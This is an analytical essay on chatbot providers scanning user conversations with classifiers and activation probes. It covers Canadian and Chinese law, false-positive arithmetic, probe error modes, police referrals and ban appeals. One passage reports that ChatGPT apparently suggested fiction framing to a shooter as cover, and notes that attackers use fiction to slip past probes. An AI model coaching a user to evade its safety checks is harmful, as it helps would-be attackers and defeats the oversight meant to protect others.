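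British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the law already applies to technology companies. The RCMP said that every company it had asked for information had complied, so ordinary requests for records after a crime seem to have caused no difficulty.

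### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's main legislative answer is *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the RCMP, but it doesn't create a duty to notify the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, because it doesn't require a credible or imminent plan.

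Providers of large chatbots would also have to send the Commission a safety plan. It would have to describe their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. Christakis notes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of such referrals are now almost entirely hidden from the public, so publishing even the numbers alone would be an improvement.

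The proposed Digital Safety Act is less clear about whether providers must search. Section 12 states that nothing in the Act requires a provider to search proactively for "harmful content", though regulations may require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material. But section 51 requires a chatbot to break off immediately if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A chatbot can do that only if something checks every conversation for such statements.

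These sections don't formally contradict each other, because "harmful content" is defined as seven categories, such as content that incites violence, and a user's statement that he wants to hurt himself isn't one of them. In practice, though, section 51 amounts to a duty to detect such statements. The language model might recognise them by itself, but a probe would be a fast way to comply and would need little compute. Providers would also have to keep the records needed to show whether they were complying, which might include logs of when the detector flagged a statement.

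Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that section 51 would expose users to the police because a "crisis intervention service" could include the RCMP. This seems to misread the section, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to help and doesn't mention sending the conversation anywhere. Section 52 is a better basis for the worry, because it requires providers to take "any measures" that later regulations set out for the same situations. The government could argue that this covers notifying the police.

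Guidelines can also gain force through lawsuits. Law professor Robert Diab told The Canadian Press in September that the bill's duties would make cases against AI companies easier to argue. A victim's lawyer would probably cite the notification guidelines as the standard a responsible provider should have met. A provider worried about being sued might treat the guidelines as mandatory and refer more people than they call for.

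The bill is not yet law and may change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they will decide which amendments pass. Setting up the Commission is then expected to take 18 months, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), so its guidelines may not appear before 2028.

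Any compulsory measure would also have to satisfy Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill and the Charter, says that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. This limit may be one reason the drafters avoided an explicit duty to search.

Canada is handling police access to data separately, in a "lawful access" bill, C-22. In June the government cut off debate to pass the bill despite privacy objections, Global News reported in *Liberals dismiss 'tinfoil hat' privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026). A Senate committee amended it on 25 November to strengthen its privacy safeguards, according to Bronskill's *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill* (2026).

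### China's rules on detecting and reporting

China imposes the duties that American and Canadian lawmakers have so far avoided. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activity must keep records, report the activity and act against the user, for instance by restricting or closing the account. The banned content includes incitement to subvert state power and threats to national unity, as well as what most countries prohibit, such as child abuse material.

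A Chinese technical standard from 2024 calls on providers to check what users type, with keywords, classification models or other methods, and to take steps such as suspending users who enter prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. This fills most of a gap in the *Measures*, which refer to what a provider "discovers" and so might seem to let providers choose not to look.

A probe is a classification model, so it would fit these rules without technical changes. A probe for incitement to subversion would differ from a weapons probe only in its training examples and, perhaps, its threshold. The fourth premise describes existing law for providers operating in China. For providers elsewhere, China's rules show that a state can write such a demand in a few paragraphs, but they aren't evidence that democracies will do the same, particularly since China was censoring online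 services long before chatbots existed.

### Pressure from victims and litigants

Much of the pressure on OpenAI to watch and report more came from people who had been hurt. Kristie Carrier, a mother in New Brunswick whose daughter died by suicide, has asked a Californian court to make OpenAI adopt "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm and submit to independent safety audits. Some legislatures have encouraged such suits. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy told Canadian ministers in a memo that a Californian law on companion chatbots, in force since January, lets families sue.

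Other litigants want records. Christakis reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give the other side in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million. The *New York Times* wanted them as evidence about OpenAI, but nearly all of the users had no part in the dispute. No "AI privilege" protects their conversations the way legal privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer. A person's conversations could also be demanded in a divorce or a dispute with an employer.

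These pressures conflict. The June 2025 flag is the plaintiffs' best evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases because it lets them argue that OpenAI knew. Copyright suits give providers a reason to delete scores and chats quickly, but a company facing a wrongful-death suit may want those records to show how carefully it reviewed them.

British Columbia's lawsuit is unusual because the plaintiff is a government. If the province gets the order it wants, an American judge in a civil case could require conversations to be monitored and reported under rules that neither the United States Congress nor Canada's Parliament has passed.

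### Whether providers can refuse

Given these cases, any large provider that scans will almost certainly face some pressure, but it is much less certain that the provider will give way. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after reports that the government had secretly ordered it to build a way in. Apple had in a sense refused the order, but British users still lost the protection.

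In 2016, Apple could argue that the government wanted it to create something that didn't exist. Google escaped geofence warrants by making itself unable to answer them. OpenAI had no comparable argument in the copyright case, since it plainly held the conversations, and it lost. These few cases suggest that a company's technical inability to comply protects users better than its willingness to fight. A provider that runs probes on all its traffic becomes more able to comply, though the change is smaller than it would have been for Apple, because the provider could already read its users' chats.

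Bill C-34 is the best evidence against a steady move towards compulsory scanning. The Canadian government proposed it after the killing of eight people, when the government had a majority in the House of Commons and the public was very angry at OpenAI. It still proposed guidelines on notifying the police rather than a duty to do so, and disclaimed any general duty to search. The European Union's member governments also dropped compulsory scanning from their position on the child abuse regulation. Democratic legislatures can evidently decline to require scanning even when the case for action is strong.

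The informal demands met much less resistance. OpenAI made its commitments to Canada within two days of a meeting, although any legal duty is years away. A provider could limit such pressure by publishing every government request to change a target, threshold or referral rule, along with its response. The transparency reports EFF proposes would count legal demands for user data, so they might omit a minister's request to lower a threshold.

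## False accusations

The fifth premise against client-side scanning is that even rare errors harm many innocent people when a system checks everybody. This premise doesn't depend on phones or encryption, and activation scanning will certainly make many errors. The harm they do depends on how the provider responds to a flag.

If a chemical-weapons probe flags the farm worker's question about his insecticide but a second check clears it, he never learns of the false positive. If the chatbot declines to answer (a wrongful refusal), he loses some useful information, but he can reword the question or ask a doctor, and nobody has formed an opinion of him. If the provider closes his account (a wrongful ban), he may lose saved work as well as access. A ban for seeking weapons is also a false accusation, though only he and the company know of it. If the company refers him to law enforcement, the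 same accusation reaches people who can search his home and arrest him.

More serious errors should be much rarer, because each one requires a further decision. Critics therefore exaggerate when they multiply a false-positive rate by the number of users and call the result "people accused". But a provider that cites only its small number of referrals leaves out the users it banned.

### How many flags are right

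Suppose a scanner checks 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it produces 950 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.05% matches the share of queries that Anthropic's weapons cascade refused, so it is a plausible figure for a good system, but the number of harmful exchanges is a guess. In general, if $b$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the scanner catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

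$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

A more sensitive scanner that caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be more than fifty times lower, at about one in 105,000.

The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common the harm is. With 100,000 harmful exchanges instead of 1,000, it would be about 66%. Requests for help with hacking are presumably far more common than requests for nerve agents, so a much larger share of a cyber probe's flags might be correct, even with a somewhat higher false-positive rate.

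A low share of correct flags is tolerable in a first filter. Nearly everyone who sets off an airport metal detector is carrying keys or wearing a belt, and few people mind because the alarm only leads to a closer look. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one led straight to an arrest.

### The same people, over and over

Someone who has three conversations a day with a chatbot will have about 1,000 in a year. If all of them are innocent, and the scanner's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

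$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39$$

So about 39% of such users would get at least one false flag a year. This is only an illustration, and the assumption that errors are independent is wrong, because a probe's errors depend on what people write about, and people tend to write about the same things from week to week.

Suppose instead that the scanner flags 5% of the innocent exchanges of 1% of users, such as toxicologists and crime novelists, and never flags anyone else. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%, but each of those users now gets about 50 false flags a year. Real traffic is probably somewhere between these two cases.

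Requiring a minimum number of flags, like Apple's threshold of 30 matches, is therefore a poor safeguard for a probe. If a provider reviewed every account with ten flags, it would pick out nearly all of the toxicologists. Exempting users who prove that they are chemists would probably work, but the provider would have to collect evidence of who its users are and where they work.

A single published error rate does not show any of this. A provider could truthfully report that 99.95% of innocent exchanges pass without a flag even if its chatbot were nearly useless to a poisons laboratory.

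### What probes get wrong

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a wrong answer from the model could do real harm. They then looked for inputs that the probes misclassified. Detecting high stakes is a different task from detecting misuse, so the probes' error rates don't carry over to a weapons probe, but the kinds of mistake they made are still informative.

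One cause of false accusations is a probe reacting to an alarming word in a harmless sentence. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples for probes meant to detect high-stakes conversations. To try to stop the probes from relying on words such as "emergency", they trained a simple classifier that only counted words, and removed the examples it could sort most confidently. Even so, the finished probe rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. A probe for violence could presumably make the same mistake when a photographer writes about shooting a wedding.

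Joking about a serious subject had the opposite effect and lowered the score, so these probes would miss real danger in a joke more often than they would take a harmless joke seriously. A probe with another target might err in either direction. Dark jokes about killing one's boss are common, and a probe's ability to recognise them probably depends on whether its developers included such jokes among the harmless examples.

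Fiction is harder to classify because attackers use it as cover, a trick that ChatGPT reportedly suggested to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A provider that knows this trick will label some fictional requests as harmful, and the probe will then probably give higher scores to real novelists' requests. Exempting fiction would make the probe easy to evade, so a provider that wants to catch people who use the trick will have to accept some of these errors.

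Long documents give a probe more chances to make a mistake, and much of the text may not be the user's own. A woman might paste in forty threatening messages from a former partner and ask how to get a court order. The probe scores the text the model processes, and the provider cannot tell from a high score that she is the victim. Translators, lawyers and teachers face milder versions of the same problem.

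Probes falsely flag scientists and security workers more often than other people, as both Anthropic and Google found when they tested theirs. Better training could fix part of this. But if a student and a poisoner type the same words into the same model, with no earlier conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. The provider has to refuse both or answer both, unless it knows something else about them.

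Text classifiers share most of these weaknesses. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their probes caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, and Llama 3.3 70B, judging the text directly, caught about 55%. The text method's advantage is too small to make false accusations a problem specific to activations.

The most encouraging result is that a small number of labelled examples improved the probes. Probes trained only on artificial examples had a 0.91 chance of scoring a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation used in the test raised this to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. A provider could do the equivalent by labelling a few hundred real conversations, which is a small intrusion for a large gain, especially if the users have agreed to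 it.

### Why a score is weaker than a match

When a hash scanner flags a photo, a reviewer can compare it with the original, which somebody has already judged to be illegal. The scanner can be wrong, but whether the two pictures are the same is a question with a definite answer.

A probe flags a conversation because its activations resemble those of labelled examples, so there is no original to compare it with, and people disagree about the labels. When McKenzie and colleagues had people label conversations as high- or low-stakes, two annotators agreed only 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels, which the researchers used for testing, matched the human ones 86.7% of the time. "Harmful" may be easier to define than "high-stakes", particularly with a written policy, but borderline cases will remain.

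The score also doesn't show what caused it. Even if a reviewer can see where in a conversation it rose, the rise could come from the word "sarin", a hostile tone or an actual plan.

Worse, a score looks like a probability of guilt. Suppose developers trained a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and that on this mixture its scores are accurate, so that 93% of the examples scoring 0.93 really are harmful. In live traffic, where harmful exchanges are much rarer, the same score means something very different. If $s$ is the score, $\pi$ the harmful share of the training examples and $b$ the harmful share of live traffic, then

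$$\text{odds of harm} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

For $s = 0.93$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $b = 1/100{,}000$, the odds are about 1 to 7,500. This assumes that live traffic otherwise resembles the training examples, which it won't exactly. A scanner that flags only 0.05% of innocent exchanges would probably need a threshold much closer to 1. A police officer who sees "Chemical weapons, 0.93" beside a name is unlikely to do this calculation.

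Real scores may not be accurate even on familiar data. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained consistently gave lower scores than the labels justified. The researchers note that this needn't matter for a filter, but that the scores would need correcting before anyone used them to make decisions about users.

Companies can at least distinguish hash matches from classifier detections when they report somebody. Anthropic (2026) does this in its published figures on child abuse. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Anthropic doesn't say how many of either kind were mistaken, but errors in the classifier's reports would be the greater concern.

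### The father and the doctor's photos

A classifier of that kind caused the best-known false accusation from automated scanning, which the *New York Times* reported in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud, where software for finding new abuse images flagged them. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, family photos and phone number, all of which were with Google.

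Google reported him, and the San Francisco police got warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account. The *Times* found a second father, in Houston, with nearly the same story.

Google employees usually look at photos before the company reports them, so a person probably reviewed these. The reviewer could see what the picture showed but not why the father had taken it, because the explanation was in a conversation with a nurse. Someone reviewing a flagged chat often has more context, since the user may have given a reason a few lines earlier, as the farm worker does when he mentions his tremor. But many people don't explain themselves to a chatbot because they don't expect to have to.

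The police corrected their part of the mistake within a year, but the company never corrected its own, even though it had the police report. An investigation has to end in a decision about whether someone did something wrong, whereas a company can leave an account closed without making one.

### How many reports the police can use

Figures from European police suggest that useless reports are common. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that about 48% were not criminally relevant under German law. Irish police figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022, covered 4,192 referrals. About 20% contained child abuse material, and 471 (11%) were false positives. The council also complained that the police were keeping files on people they had cleared.

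The 48% of reports found irrelevant in Germany can include accurate ones, for example reports of material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. The totals also mix hash matches, classifier flags and user reports, so they give neither an error rate for scanners nor a comparison of the methods. The Irish figure of 11% is closer to a rate of false accusation, and it is high for reports that mostly concern images. Reports about what somebody meant in a conversation will probably be false more often.

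The difference between a mistaken report and an irrelevant one may be slight for the people reported, because in both cases the police have their name in connection with child abuse.

### Three chats that reached the police

Cases involving chatbots are fewer and more recent, and none of them clearly involves a probe.

On 3 April 2026 the RAID, a French police tactical unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, he had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI detected the exchange and alerted the French authorities through Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal online content. Police searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing except ask an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized against his will after his release from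 custody.

How the FBI learned of a private chat is unclear. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* discusses the episode among cases of providers referring users to the police, which suggests that OpenAI reported the chat. If the man typed what the reports describe, whatever flagged him identified his words correctly, and any mistake lay in treating him as someone about to kill. The intervention may also have helped him, although it is frightening for psychiatric treatment to begin with armed police.

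In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude shortly after 5 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office. Twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these details from press coverage of the arrest report. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

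The investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). That sounds more like a text filter than a probe, though sheriff's detectives may not know the details of the system. The case is therefore weak evidence of how accurate activation scanning is.

The woman later told the police that she uses AI like a diary. She may well have written exactly what the software detected, so her defence doesn't show that the flag was an error. It raises the harder question of whether violent words count as a threat if their author thinks nobody is reading.

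Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. The law covers messages sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A prosecutor can argue that a Claude chat qualifies because Anthropic's staff could read it, and did. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows the company to share data with the police to prevent serious harm. The defence can rely on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the United States Supreme Court held that the state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. It is not obvious that someone who believes she is writing in a diary has done that. Still, a sheriff's deputy who learned about the new gun would have good reason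 to worry.

Her arraignment was due on 2 November. It is unclear from press coverage whether she has entered a plea. A verdict wouldn't settle whether Anthropic was right to report her, because Anthropic had to decide from a few lines whether somebody might soon die, which is not the question before the court. She could be acquitted even if the report was reasonable, and a conviction wouldn't prove that she had intended to shoot anyone.

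The third case looks like a success. A Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system detected this, the company reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. This account comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry rates it as plausible that the report prevented harm. The arrest doesn't establish the man's guilt, but a detailed plan to kill a named person is much better evidence than an outburst against a building.

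Such referrals are becoming more common, or at least more visible. In *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) counted at least three chatbot conversations that had reached the police since August. News coverage is a poor guide to how often referrals are mistaken. Journalists hear about a referral if it ends in an arrest, but probably nobody writes about it if officers visit a screenwriter, find no threat and leave.

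### Bans and appeals

Wrongful bans are easier to count because users can appeal. Anthropic has published figures for four half-years:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
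| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The share of appealed bans that Anthropic overturned was fairly steady through 2025. It was about one in 24 in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), about one in 35 in early 2025, and about one in 31 in the second half of 2025. In early 2026 it was more than one in ten, while the number of bans rose nearly eightfold.

One explanation is that Anthropic banned accounts faster and less carefully. It may also have become more generous on appeal, or a single faulty rule may have banned many innocent accounts that the company then restored together. The published totals don't show which explanation is right. They also cover every kind of ban, including bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't give an error rate for misuse detection, let alone for probes.

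The appeal figures give rough bounds on the share of bans that were mistaken. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, which is close to a minimum. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That is surely far too high, because spammers with hundreds of throwaway accounts rarely bother to appeal, and people with a good case are more likely to. But some innocent users also give up, and Anthropic may reject good appeals.

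Even this much information is missing for referrals over threats of violence. Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it received two government demands for the content of chats (covering eight accounts), 20 demands for other data, and no emergency requests. A count of government requests wouldn't include referrals that a company makes on its own initiative, such as the one in the Florida woman's case.

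### What human review buys, and what it costs

Providers can reasonably reply to the arithmetic about false flags that a flag is only the first step in a review. Suppose employees read all of the roughly 51,000 flagged exchanges in the earlier example, recognise 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. They would make 855 correct accusations and 500 false ones, so 63% of accusations would be correct, compared with under 2% of flags. These rates are guesses too, but a careful reader would remove most of the errors.

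Five hundred false accusations would still be a lot, particularly if the 100 million exchanges were one day's traffic. Reviewers would also have read about 50,000 innocent conversations, or 53 for every harmful one. In Macnish's diary example, a probe that only scores a chat leaves the diary more or less shut, while human review opens it. Human review, the safeguard against false accusations, therefore causes the loss of privacy that supporters of machine scanning say they avoid.

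A provider can send fewer innocent exchanges to human reviewers by adding a second automatic check before the human one. Anthropic's cascade similarly runs a second check before it refuses an answer. A second check helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly flags 1% of innocent exchanges and their errors are independent, both will flag only one in 10,000. If the same innocent chemistry questions mislead both, the figure could be close to one in 100. Even if one check is a probe and the other is a text classifier, the innocent users flagged by both will tend to be those whose work looks most dangerous.

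Reviewers also make predictable mistakes. Someone who opens a chat labelled "Chemical weapons, 0.93" is already suspicious, and people who work with automated warnings often defer to them. Companies also face much more legal risk from missing a dangerous user than from reporting an innocent one. OpenAI faces lawsuits over its failure to report a user in the Tumbler Ridge case, and it has loosened its criteria for telling the police. More referrals may save lives, but if the looser criteria mostly bring in weaker cases, a larger share of the people reported will be harmless.

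Hiding the scan's score from reviewers would be an easy improvement, since they could then judge the conversation as if it had reached them at random. Mixing in some conversations that no system had flagged would show how often reviewers wrongly find misuse, but it would also expose more private conversations.

It is less clear that showing reviewers less text would help. A provider could protect the rest of the conversation by displaying only the passage that raised the score. But if that passage is "How much of this would it take to cause muscle weakness?", the reviewer would need the farm worker's earlier message about his tremor to see that the question is innocent, and that is the message he would least want a stranger to read.

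## What users and the public are owed: notice, appeal and audit

The farm worker can explain that he sprays insecticide for a living, but only if somebody tells him that software has flagged him as a possible poisoner. Programmers extracted Apple's NeuralHash from iPhones and tested it within weeks. Activation scanning is worse than phone scanning in this respect, because nobody outside a provider can extract and test a probe that runs on its servers, so users depend on what the provider discloses.

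"Transparency" covers several separate duties, and a provider can meet one while neglecting the rest:

- Notice: telling users that software scans their conversations.
- Purpose: telling them what the scan is for.
- Figures: publishing how often the scan is wrong and how many users the company reports to the police.
- Review: explaining a decision to the person it affects, and having a human reconsider it.
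- Audit: letting outsiders check the company's account.

Four laws are most relevant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any use of personal data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that carry or store users' content, such as social networks, and its AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train the largest models. None mentions activation scanning, and a provider could probably comply with all four without telling users that it scans activations as well as text.

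### Notice that the scan happens

Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data must tell people why it will use the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The company doesn't generally have to describe its methods, so a stated purpose of "to prevent misuse" would probably cover a probe, a text classifier and an employee reading the chat.

The DSA comes closer to requiring disclosure. A company's terms must describe the "measures and tools" it uses to moderate content, including algorithmic decisions and human review. How far this applies to chatbots is unsettled, because a chatbot writes half of the conversation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services covered, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as falling under the law.

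The AI Act requires providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI. It also requires notice of emotion recognition, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a probe that estimated a user's distress from typed words would fall outside it.

OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that they scan. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2026) reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The company's list of the data it collects includes prompts, uploads, device details and location, but nothing that the model computes from them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists its detection tools as classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other automated systems". Probes are a type of classifier, so the list is accurate, but few readers would guess that it includes them.

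Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* tells users that the company's "detection models" flag harmful content and sometimes make mistakes. It also says Anthropic may temporarily make these models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, so thresholds can differ between users. If the company counts false flags as violations, a toxicologist whose questions keep setting off the detector could end up with a stricter threshold.

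In its DSA report, Anthropic describes its classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models", which does not cover linear probes. The description may have been correct, because the report covers May to December 2025 and Anthropic was only testing its new weapons probe at the end of that period. The plainest statement that Anthropic checks everyone is in a research abstract, where Cunningham and colleagues write that lightweight classifiers "screen all traffic", so researchers have had better notice than users.

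For most users, what a company does with a flag matters much more than whether a probe or a text classifier produced it. A privacy policy should still mention activations, because storing them in effect stores the conversation. One accurate sentence would be enough, such as "We scan the model's internal computations and delete them after each reply."

### What the scan is for

The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes for collecting personal data and bars it from reusing the data in ways incompatible with them. Selling advertising based on a weapons score would almost certainly break this rule. Scanning for a new kind of misuse probably wouldn't, since companies define their purposes broadly.

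Anthropic broadened its privacy policy in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, the new text adds protecting "your safety or that of any other person" to the reasons for using personal data. It also lets Anthropic disclose data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The older version already permitted disclosure to protect people's health and safety, so the change in substance may be small. But someone who read only Anthropic's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, would have learned just that the company had "added clarity" about sharing data with third parties.

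Anthropic lets people opt out of having their chats used to train its models, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review, which users may not expect. Anthropic detaches flagged content from the user's identity before training its safety classifiers on it, and may reconnect the two to enforce its rules. A mistaken flag could therefore override the farm worker's opt-out for that conversation, even if the model answered his question.

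The laws written for AI cover only some detection targets. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. Both cover a weapons probe but mostly leave out classifiers for age or self-harm, although detecting those reveals more about ordinary users.

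Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps address the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Regulators may therefore know about a probe that users have never heard of.

### Error and referral figures

The DSA is the only one of the four laws that clearly requires companies to report error rates. Companies within its scope must report each year on the purposes, accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The EU's standard template groups accuracy by service and, for the largest platforms, by language, so an average dominated by spam would probably hide a weapons probe's mistakes. OpenAI's letter has two sentences on automated tools, and the numbers are in spreadsheets.

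Companies count government requests for user data more carefully than the disclosures they make voluntarily. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. It gives no figure for users whom OpenAI voluntarily reported to the police. Google and Meta have also long published counts of government requests, but for their whole businesses rather than their chatbots specifically.

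On 30 October, OpenAI released its first figure for referrals to law enforcement, which was more than 200 between July and September, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is more than the number of government requests for content in the previous six months, so voluntary reports may now be a major route by which chats reach the police. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't give the countries, the outcomes or any earlier figure for comparison. The company has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular numbers.

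The most useful addition would be the number of referrals in which police found no credible threat. OpenAI may not always know this, because police don't have to tell it what they found. But it knows how many flagged conversations its staff read for each referral, and could publish that immediately.

#### When a company calls the police

Only OpenAI has published something like a threshold for notifying the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it promises to do so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". These are the flexible criteria that OpenAI described to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The standard is vague, but an outsider could at least use it to criticise a particular decision.

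Anthropic's policy tells users when the company may share their data, but not when it will. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the company hasn't published who decides, how quickly, or by what standard. In one of his cases, a user claimed on a Friday in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man later said he had been joking, and as of early September he had not been arrested. Four days seems slow if the threat was real, but reasonable if the company was deciding whether he was joking. Without a published standard, it is hard to judge whether the company should have acted sooner.

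Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities about information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, its provider would have to report such a suspicion even when the danger is not imminent.

| Provider | What it tells users | Where model internals appear | Standard for telling the police |
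|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Detection models" flag harmful content | Research papers and model announcements | May share data to prevent serious harm |
| OpenAI | Classifiers and other automated systems monitor content | System card for GPT-5.6 | "Imminent and credible risk", applied flexibly |
| Google | Human reviewers may read Gemini chats | Research paper on Gemini probes | General emergency terms; no chatbot standard known |
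| Meta | Classifiers check Incognito Chat inside the enclave | No known disclosure | General emergency terms; no chatbot standard known |

### Reasons and review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human review. A refused answer probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but a report to the police would be, and losing an account that contains years of work might be.

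Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German agency that sold credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A court might reason similarly about a probe if reviewers nearly always confirmed its flags. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer reads the conversation, while a bank might see little beyond the score.

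In the version of its privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic says it makes no solely automated decisions of this kind. But it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for one minute would take more than 1,000 staff hours a day. Presumably employees approve bans in batches, or Anthropic doesn't consider most bans significant enough to count. Either would be reasonable for spam accounts, but a toxicologist whose account is banned can't tell which applied to her.

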